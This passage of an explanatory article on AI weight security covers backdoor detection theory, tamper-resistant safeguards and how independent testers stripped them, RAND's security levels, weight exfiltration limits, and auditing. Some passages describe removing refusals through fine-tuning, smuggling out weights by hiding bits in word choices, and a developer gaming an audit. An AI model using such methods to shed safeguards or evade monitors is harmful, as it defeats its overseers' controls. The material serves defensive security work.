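Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeps only the last two digits of the result, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 47 + 85 safely, a user can pick a random number, say 30, and ask the program for 47 + 30, which is 77, and 85 − 30, which is 55. The user then asks for 77 + 55, which gives 32, the last two digits of 47 + 85. Each of the three answers is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error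 very unlikely. Tampering with the program's answer to 47 + 85 wouldn't matter, because the user almost never asks that question directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. Their methods require neither the weights nor any assumption about how the attacker altered the model. But they rely on a known relationship between the correct answers to different inputs, and the researchers show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Nobody knows how to break a question such as "Is this code secure?" into random questions whose answers determine the answer to the original.

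Adding random noise to the input and taking a majority vote of the model's answers is simpler, but it works only if most nearby inputs get uncorrupted answers. An attacker who knows about this defence can corrupt the answers for all the inputs near a chosen one.

### Defences that depend on how easy a model is to learn

An inspector might also catch a backdoor when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game in four steps:

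1. The attacker chooses an honest yes-or-no function from a known class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which it is.

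The defender can try to predict the function's answer to the given input from its answers to a small random sample of other inputs. The sample probably contains no altered answers, so the prediction usually matches what the unaltered function would return. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority prediction, and raises an alarm if it differs from the function's actual answer.

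How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can output either answer for one number but can't output yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. A defender with unlimited computing power fails with probability roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million, the product is 0.0001. If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, the product is 1 and there is no useful guarantee.

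Limited computing power makes defence harder. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all logical circuits of moderate size, and because neural networks can imitate such circuits, no efficient defence works for all networks either. Networks produced by ordinary training may still be easier to defend.

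Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that, when all inputs are equally likely, takes only as long as running the tree once. This is faster than learning the tree, so examining how a model reaches its answer can be easier than learning to predict the answer.

In this game the trigger is picked at random, which favours the defender. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, but Christiano and colleagues need random triggers because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily make the backdoor undetectable.

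### Checking the training instead of the weights

If a customer can't tell from the finished weights whether the trainer was honest, they could ask for proof that the training followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues discussed this defence against their own attack in 2022. The proof has to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the program, because an attacker can plant a white-box backdoor just by choosing those numbers dishonestly. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest.

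Proving that a model was trained as requested takes considerably more work than training it. The proof helps only when the customer knows exactly what training to request and needs someone else's computers to run it. Most companies that buy a language model also rely on the developer to choose the data and method. If the developer used poisoned data, even a perfect proof of training would certify a backdoored model.

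### Comparison with ordinary software

The theoretical limit on inspecting ordinary programs is even stricter. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as ever outputting a password. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property, however much computing power is available.

Questions about a single pass through a neural network are decidable in principle, because the pass always ends and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, all of which could be tried. In practice, there are far too many to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

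Programmers still review code, because Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. A reviewer can prove things about one particular program, or reject code that is too tangled to check. Type checkers do this automatically and reject some correct programs along with the faulty ones. Developers of neural networks can likewise restrict themselves to models they have trained to be verifiable, though these are small and less capable.

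Review is less effective for networks than for code, because no programmer can explain or rewrite an unclear part. Ladner and colleagues describe verification as successful for conventionally designed systems but an open problem for neural networks.

An engineer can sometimes avoid verifying a large model by putting a small, verified component in front of it. The paper on the sentence-classification problems suggests using verified classifiers to screen what users send to a larger language model. The guarantee covers the filter's decisions within the verified ranges, but whatever passes the filter still reaches an unverified model.

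## Making weights resist modification

Anyone who has a copy of a model can change its weights. Hashes, weight diffs and scans reveal changes to people who check for them, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to check. The most a developer can do is make useful changes difficult, which researchers call tamper resistance.

Papers often measure an attacker's effort in fine-tuning steps, but one step may process a few thousand tokens or more than a hundred thousand, so tokens and computing time are easier to compare. The attacker may also have to collect suitable training text. An attack can damage the model's general ability too, and the model is useless to the attacker if it answers every harmful request with nonsense.

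Developers must balance resistance to tampering against the model's usefulness. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out that overwriting the weights with noise would resist tampering very well but leave no useful model. They also assume that attackers will spend much less than the original training cost, because anyone who could afford that could train a model without safeguards.

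Most chat models rely on refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in place. The |x| network can have a similar safeguard:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 100)

The third neuron keeps the output at 100 for every input above 100. If someone sets its output weight to zero, an input of 150 returns 150 again, because the first neuron still computes it. Refusals in real models are also easy to remove. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites work that removed them with a few steps of fine-tuning.

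### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) to make safeguards last longer. It attacks the model repeatedly during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail:

1. Add an ordinary safeguard, for example one that disrupts the model's activations on dangerous subjects.
2. In the inner loop, copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
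3. Measure how much of the safeguard is left in the copy, and compute which changes to the copy's weights would strengthen it.
4. In the outer loop, apply those changes to the original model, along with changes that preserve its other abilities. Repeat with different simulated attacks.

The outer loop minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

λ₁ · (average of L_safe(attack(θ))) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_safe is low when the safeguard survives, and L_keep is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities.

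An exact gradient would have to account for every step of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If an attack moves a weight from 2 to 2.5, and the safeguard would be stronger at 2.4, TAR lowers the original weight from 2 to 1.9 so that the same shift ends at 2.4.

The choice of L_safe matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high error for the attacker, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell. Rewarding spread-out (high-entropy) predictions eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step. They reported that TAR resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 attacks. Qi and colleagues quote a later claim of 5,000 steps and 28 attacks.

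### Disrupting harmful representations

TAR's starting safeguard resembles several methods that change a model's activations on harmful text. RepNoise pushes these activations towards random noise in every layer. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes them towards a random vector and is designed to keep activations on other text the same. Circuit breaking trains adapters that make the new activations perpendicular to the old ones. For example, if a harmful text originally produces the activation (3, 4), a later neuron with weights (3, 4) computes 25. If circuit breaking changes the activation to (−4, 3), the neuron computes 0.

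These methods may leave most of the computation that produced the old activations intact, so a little training can make it usable again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the model was fine-tuned on harmless encyclopedia text, so a user could remove the safeguard by accident.

### Making fine-tuning destructive or slow

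Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models in 2023. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) applies the idea to language models with "gradient traps", which make harmful fine-tuning degrade or even ruin the model. If every update that lowers the error on harmful text raises the error on ordinary text by the same amount, an attacker who trains long enough to get harmful answers also loses the ability that made the model worth attacking. But the trap doesn't protect against someone who gets harmful answers without fine-tuning.

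Another approach is to slow down all fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) does this by changing the singular values of the weight matrices while preserving what the model computes. The |x| network shows why this can work. If the developer multiplies the first neuron's input weight by 100 and divides its output weight by 100, small changes to the output weight have 100 times the effect. With plain gradient descent, updates must then be about 5,000 times smaller to avoid overshooting, which is far too small for the rest of the network. But in a network this small, anyone who notices the imbalance can reverse it.

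*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) instead replaces parts of the model with deeper modules that do the same job but are harder to train. In the designers' own tests, several attacks that exploit knowledge of the lock, including training ordinary layers to imitate the new modules, failed to make fine-tuning efficient again. Such a lock also hinders harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

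### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

A model can't reveal facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They flagged documents that contained enough terms from a blocklist, and removed all of these, 8.4% of the total, from the first 500 billion tokens of training data. For the last 50 billion tokens, one version of the filter again removed every flagged document, while another used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

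The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on expert biology questions, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The questions are harmless in themselves, but answering them correctly suggests that a model has related dangerous knowledge. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge.

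However, the attack costs little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200, which would be roughly right for all four runs in the study. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to create, but an attacker who can reuse existing data avoids most of that expense.

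Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on the biology questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when a model was both fine-tuned and given the information. Filtering is less suited to preventing general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on specialized facts.

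*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents to make filtering more durable. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU, compared with 1.5 times for document filtering.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model:

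| Safeguard | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, suppression made the attack about 20 times as long, but the attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text the model was trained on. The suppressed model's advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

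Document filtering lasted only 100,000 tokens here, compared with about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and subjects differ, but the way recovery is measured probably matters more. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and vocabulary, while answering expert questions requires particular facts. Token counts from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the papers define recovery the same way.

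It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to attack. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, and left out data on viral proteins. Fine-tuning restored the missing ability at every model size. The compute needed rose from at most 0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations) for a model with 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 for one with 3 billion. Even the larger amount cost less than $80. The share of the original training tokens needed for recovery also rose with model size, whereas the study of token-level filtering found that it fell with size in ordinary language models.

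### Locked and encrypted weights

A developer can also distribute weights that don't work without a key. *CryptoTensors* (2025) extends the safetensors format with encryption. An authorized user's software gets the key from a server and decrypts the weights, so someone who only copies the file can't load the model.

Model locking leaves the file readable but makes the network perform badly without the key. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key is a small set of important weights that the owner withholds. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens earlier locks because it changes weights that must stay fixed for the lock to work. This version confines authorized updates to the withheld weights, so these updates don't weaken the lock. *LLA* (2025) adds units to the network that need a key stored in tamper-proof hardware, so the owner can publish all the other parameters. Similar locks exist for image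 generators, but the survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes this family of methods as still small compared with methods for proving ownership.

Someone without the key may be able to replace withheld weights by training new ones. If the owner of the |x| network withholds its two output weights, a and b, the network computes a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x). An outsider who knows that inputs of 1 and −1 should both return 1 can work out that a and b are 1. A large model has far more to recover, but the lock still protects it only to the extent that this retraining is hard. Encryption avoids this weakness because it leaves an outsider no working weights to start from.

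With either method, someone who has the key and can read the decrypted or unlocked weights can copy them, fine-tune them and publish the result. Changing the key later protects new files but not copies that are already unlocked. Keeping the key in hardware makes it harder to leak, but the hardware must also prevent the user from reading the unlocked weights or anything equivalent to them. Locks therefore help against theft and unpaid use but can't stop misuse by an authorized customer.

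### Independent tests of durability

Qi and colleagues tested published models protected by RepNoise and TAR, mostly with the kinds of attack that the designers claimed these protections would resist. The original RepNoise tests used a fixed order of training examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the worst runs at two settings made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

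TAR failed in the same way. The protected model scored about 25% on a four-choice test of dangerous biology, no better than guessing. Its designers had reported that two of three attacks completely failed to raise this score. When Qi and colleagues ran each of the three attacks five times, the best run of each scored over 60%, close to the original model. A standard training program and slightly different settings made the attacks more reliable. Much of TAR's remaining protection came from a jump in the error at the start of fine-tuning, which the new settings avoided. TAR's designers had chosen a different loss to try to eliminate a similar weakness.

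One version of TAR hadn't even removed the knowledge. Its score rose from about 25% to over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format, without any fine-tuning. The next version fixed this but often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions. TAR also harmed unrelated abilities:

| Test | Original model | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
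| GSM8K (school word problems) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of 21 models, including five with added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. A grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). They counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

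Each model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Compared with the undefended model, TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its general knowledge score before any attack was only 0.18 instead of about 0.45. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to attack as smaller ones. These results concern refusals and do not apply to data filtering, which the benchmark did not test.

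Some defences helped against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to resist an attacker limited to 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. In one model, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82. Such defences might therefore protect against a few harmful examples in a company's fine-tuning data, but not against someone who sets out to remove the safeguard.

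Attackers may not need to change the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that well-known methods involving no fine-tuning raised the attack success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a standard, because users who run a model themselves can more easily manipulate its prompts or activations.

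### Judging a claim of tamper resistance

A claim of tamper resistance should specify what the safeguard resists and for how long. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. Someone assessing a claim about a model can ask:

1. **Did the tests cover different kinds of attack?** They should include full fine-tuning, adapters, harmless fine-tuning, changes to activations and ordinary prompts. People who did not design the defence should run some of them.
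2. **What was the budget?** The report should give tokens, compute and the number of settings tried, as well as steps. It should also say whether the attack had succeeded by the end or the testers just stopped.
3. **How many random seeds did each attack use?** If an attack works in 30% of runs, a single test will miss it 70% of the time, but an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of success. The best run matters more than the average.
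4. **What did the model lose?** Testers should measure general ability before and after both the defence and the attack. Without a limit on lost ability, one model in *TamperBench* reached its highest harmfulness score while its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.
5. **Does the test measure knowledge?** O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the usual biology test, so they removed questions that models could answer by such tricks.
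6. **Can the model use harmful information in its prompt?** If it can, the tests should also combine supplied information with fine-tuning.

Measurements taken during an attack also show how long a model resisted. If two models are equally harmful after 1,000 steps, but one became harmful after 50 steps and the other after 900, they would get the same score on a test at the end. *TamperTest* therefore measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and summarizes resistance in one number.

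### Whether to release weights with these safeguards

Data filtering provides the best case for releasing weights with safeguards. It takes little compute compared with training, has caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities in language models, and its effects survive harmless fine-tuning. An attacker must also find suitable data and train on it, which will deter some people. Suppression during pretraining may make attacks harder still, but the only evidence so far comes from models of up to about a billion parameters, with medical knowledge standing in for dangerous knowledge.

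The evidence against relying on safeguards is stronger. Independent testers have broken most defences added after training, and in these studies recovering filtered knowledge has cost at most a few hundred dollars of compute. A developer can't recall published weights if someone later finds a cheaper attack, and one successful attacker can share the modified model with everyone else.

Filtering therefore makes sense for a model that its developer would release anyway, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safe to release. Before deciding whether to release a model, the developer should remove the safeguards from a copy and measure what that copy can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for such tests, and found no sign in public disclosures that open-weight developers were running them comprehensively. If the unprotected copy is too dangerous to publish, the developer should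 keep the weights private.

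## Controlling access to weights and auditing them

A developer that keeps its weights private still has to let some people and programs use them. Its staff train and study the model, its servers run it for customers, and outside auditors may want to inspect it. Operating systems let an owner grant separate permissions to read, write and run a file, but a weights file is hard to protect this way.

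### Reading, writing and running

Anyone who can read a weights file can copy it, then run the model, fine-tune it or remove its refusals without the developer knowing. The US research organization RAND (2024) notes that a thief would also need only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. RAND estimates that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

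The owner can't set separate permissions for different abilities within the weights file. For example, one version of the |x| network outputs both |x| and x. A customer who is allowed to compute only |x| still needs both neurons, and can subtract one neuron's output from the other's to get x. Similarly, a language model uses many of the same weights to answer questions about medicines and about poisons.

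A developer can let people run a model without reading its weights by offering it through an API or on protected hardware. An API service receives every request, so it can apply different rules to different customers and subjects, but those rules are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. Protected hardware decrypts the weights only after attestation shows that it is running approved software, so a customer can host the model without seeing them. Neither method stops a customer from training another model on the replies. RAND counts this mimicry as a threat and suggests limiting the number of requests per set of credentials.

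Someone with write access to the weights on a production server can change what every user gets, even if they can't copy the weights. According to Help Net Security, an attacker could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Once a model is published, its weights no longer need to be kept secret, but everyone who runs it still has to prevent unauthorized changes to their copy.

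### Training data in the weights

Access to weights can also expose training data, because language models memorize some of their training text. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' letters. Someone with the weights can prompt the model as often as they like, with no filter on the replies, and may recover parts of the letters. The hospital should therefore give the weights only to people who are allowed to read the letters.

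Two courts reached different conclusions in November 2025 about whether weights contain copies of training data. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" but did not decide how memorization works in detail, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). OpenAI appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). The OpenAI case had no final decision by 31 July 2026, when the same court largely sided with GEMA against the music generator Suno (Rhein-Zeitung, *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*).

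In London, Getty Images lost its claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion is an infringing copy of its photographs. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the judge held that training alters the weights but the finished model does not store the pictures. She allowed an appeal because no British court had considered the question before. If Getty wins, the weights of a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could count as an infringing copy in Britain, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) described the appeal as still current on 23 November 2026. The two courts considered different models and works, and a model can memorize a famous song without memorizing millions of photographs.

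### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts for a report on how someone might steal weights and how to prevent it. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop, and each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

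| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and logs, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people |
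| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels first include insiders at SL3, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A developer that allows this does not even meet SL2.

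RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements for data centres.

The levels are informed guesses about what would work. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also said weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

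### Few copies and separate permissions

Each additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one is stolen is 9.6% with ten copies and 63% with a hundred. The inventory of copies should include backups, earlier checkpoints, and quantized or fine-tuned versions, since a thief may find any of them just as useful. Strong protection for the main copy doesn't stop someone from stealing a forgotten one on a test server.

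Most people who work with a model don't need its weight file. A researcher studying activations can send requests to a small program that runs the model and returns only the requested activations. RAND recommends that such programs offer only simple kinds of access and use as little outside code as possible, because each extra function gives an attacker something else to exploit.

Permission to write weights should be separate from permission to read them. A training job has to create new checkpoints, but it doesn't need to overwrite released ones. A production server has to load weights, but it doesn't need to change the stored file. If the server has read-only access, an attacker who takes it over can't alter the file, and the operator can reload the weights from it.

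### Approval by two people

A storage system can block the replacement of a released checkpoint until two people have approved it. One submits the new checkpoint with its hash and a reason for the change, and the other reviews it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer to replace the checkpoint, and a thief can't do it with one stolen password.

A new hash shows the reviewer only that the file changed, so the storage system should also report the largest change to any single neuron. It should compute this figure itself, because the person submitting the checkpoint could falsify it.

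The same rule can cover reading weights. RAND's controls for SL3 include having several people approve sensitive interactions with them, such as giving someone access to an interface.

### Encryption in use

Encrypting a stored weight file protects it from someone who steals the disk. But a processor can only compute with decrypted weights, so ordinary encryption stops protecting them once the server has loaded them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, so an administrator of the machine can't read them.

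The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although they did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. It does not help if an attacker can make the approved software send out the weights, so the developer still has to keep that software small and restrict what leaves the machine.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Frontier models are so large that they are slow to steal over a restricted connection. Copying a 1 TB model at 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) takes about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. Limiting the connection to 1 MB/s increases this to about 11.6 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

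Text takes up far less room than weights, so a service limited to 1 MB/s can still send 250,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. But a thief can send the weights sooner by first quantizing them from 16 bits each to 4. This reduces a 1 TB model to 250 GB, which takes 2.9 days to send at 1 MB/s. If ten servers each have their own 1 MB/s limit, the thief can split the file among them and finish in about seven hours, so the limit has to apply to all outgoing traffic together.

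A thief who controls the server could also hide weights in its replies, for instance by choosing between two equally good words to represent a 0 or a 1. At one hidden bit per token and 250,000 tokens a second, copying out the quantized model this way would take about three months. Recomputing a random sample of replies on a trusted machine might expose the unusual word choices during that time.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are worthwhile. Some called them very effective and compatible with normal use, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely restrict legitimate work. The value of a limit probably depends on the system. A limit of 1 MB/s suits a text service better than a service that generates video or a research cluster that regularly sends checkpoints to another building. Developers can put research and production on separate networks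 so that the production limit doesn't slow research.

Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying out a disk. RAND's SL4 bans devices near the machines that hold the weights, and SL5 aims to prevent even authorized staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Traffic limits also don't protect the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on some of these methods in a brief conversation.

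### What companies and governments require

Several developers have written policies that require stronger security as models become more dangerous. When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, its new controls included limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. The controls were aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year recommends RAND's security levels for particular dangerous capabilities. These policies are voluntary, and the companies can change them.

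The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Providers can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state. That minimum roughly matches RAND's SL3. The duty ends when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

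California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. It does not require a particular level of security, so a developer with modest protection can comply by describing it accurately. Outsiders can compare the description with RAND's tables, but the description doesn't show whether the controls work.

### What auditors can find with different access

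An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. Access to internal activity also lets the auditor see activations, attention and token probabilities, and white-box access lets them read the weights as well.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Harmful replies to tested prompts, signs of a substituted model | Backdoors whose triggers nobody tries |
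| Internal activity | Unusual attention caused by a possible trigger, signs of coming misbehaviour | Mechanisms that are inactive on every tested input |
| White-box | Differences from a trusted base, unusual neurons | The purpose of many differences, backdoors already in the base |

The cryptographic results of Goldwasser and colleagues mean that black-box tests can't rule out a backdoor. An auditor who can record internal activity can also use tools such as Microsoft's trigger scanner.

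White-box access works best when the auditor can also run the model. For example, shuffling a model's neurons can hide a backdoor from a simple comparison of weights but not from a comparison of activations.

Auditors may also want to fine-tune the model to see what it can do without its refusals. They don't need to read the weights for this, because the developer can run the training on its own machines and let them query the fine-tuned model.

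### Auditing without taking a copy

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to work at the developer's premises, on a machine without an outside connection, and leave with their notes and results. This works better for an inspection that lasts a few weeks than for one that continues for years.

Auditors can also work remotely by sending the developer a program to run on the weights and getting back only a small result. Capping the size of the results limits how much of the weights a program can leak, even if the developer doesn't understand the program. For example, a scan that computes five four-byte statistics for each of 12,000 neurons produces 240 kB of results. If the developer allows that much output per day, an auditor who secretly fills every result with weights would need about 180 years to copy a 16 GB model.

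The auditor takes risks too. A developer that sees the test prompts could train the model to pass them, and one that runs the tests itself could report invented results. Protected hardware can address both problems. The developer loads the encrypted weights, the auditor loads encrypted tests, and attested software runs the tests and signs the results. Both sides have to trust the hardware, but neither has to reveal its weights or tests to the other.

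In every arrangement, the auditor has to make sure that the audited model is the one customers get, because the developer could supply a clean checkpoint for the audit and serve a different one. The audit machine can hash the weights, and the auditor can compare the hash with an attestation from the production servers.

### What laws let auditors see

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act's code of practice asks its signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can provide this access through an API, on their premises or on hardware they supply, so evaluators don't necessarily receive the weights.

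California's law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't entitle an assessor to inspect the weights. Auditors elsewhere usually depend on a contract for access, which should specify what they can access, which checkpoints are covered, and whether they can publish findings the developer dislikes.

### Microsoft's advice on provenance and agents

A company that downloads a model can't control who had access to it earlier. Zeng and colleagues recommend using traceable official releases and asking vendors for the base model, a list of modifications and evidence of any audit. They warn that popularity is not evidence of safety. They also want public hubs to show, before users can download a model, where it came from and whether anyone has audited it.

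Microsoft suggests having AI agents audit weights as well. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam replies that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who tries to evade it. He also complains that Microsoft's announcement gives no error rates. The research paper does report them, but only for edits made with Microsoft's own attack, so they do not answer his first objection.

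Any audit can miss a backdoor, so the company should also limit what the model can do. This matters most for agents, which can run commands and change files. Zeng and colleagues observe that the damage depends on the agent's permissions rather than the size of the edit, because even a short command can download and start a much larger program.

An agent should have only the permissions it needs, with no access to passwords or production systems. It should run generated code in an isolated environment with restricted network access, so that a command to download a malicious program fails. A person should approve commands, file changes and outgoing data when the consequences could be serious, and the company should log all three. These precautions work the same way whether an attacker planted a backdoor or the model makes a mistake.

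Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and people who see hundreds of requests a day will stop reading them. It is better to block actions the agent never needs and require approval only for the few that could do real harm.

### Keeping an audit record

An audit applies to a particular set of weights running in a particular system. Each entry in the audit record should therefore include the date, the hashes of the weights and configuration, and the kind of access the auditor had. If a later entry has a different hash, someone has to decide which checks to repeat.

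| Check | Evidence to keep | Who produces it | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the file | Manifest, signature, signer's identity, declared base model | Publisher, then the user who verifies it | For every new download or release |
| Access | List of copies and permissions, approvals, access logs | Whoever stores the weights | Log continuously, and review permissions every few months and when staff leave |
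| Running copy | Attestation report, hashes of weights in memory | Hardware and operator | Whenever the model loads, and at intervals for the hashes |
| Comparison with the base | Both sets of hashes, largest changes per neuron, explanation of the changes | Auditor with access to both models | Before deployment and after every update |
| Scans and trigger searches | Tool version, threshold, error rates on similar models, all candidates | Auditor | After the weights change or a better scanner appears |
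| Behavioural tests | Prompts, replies, random seeds, sampling settings | Testers who did not build the model | After a change to the weights, prompts, engine or tools |
| Agent permissions | Allowed tools, files and network addresses, logs of actions and approvals | Company that runs the agent | Log continuously, and review whenever the agent gets a new permission |

The schedule for comparing a model with its base follows Microsoft's advice. How often to run the other checks depends on how much harm the model could do.

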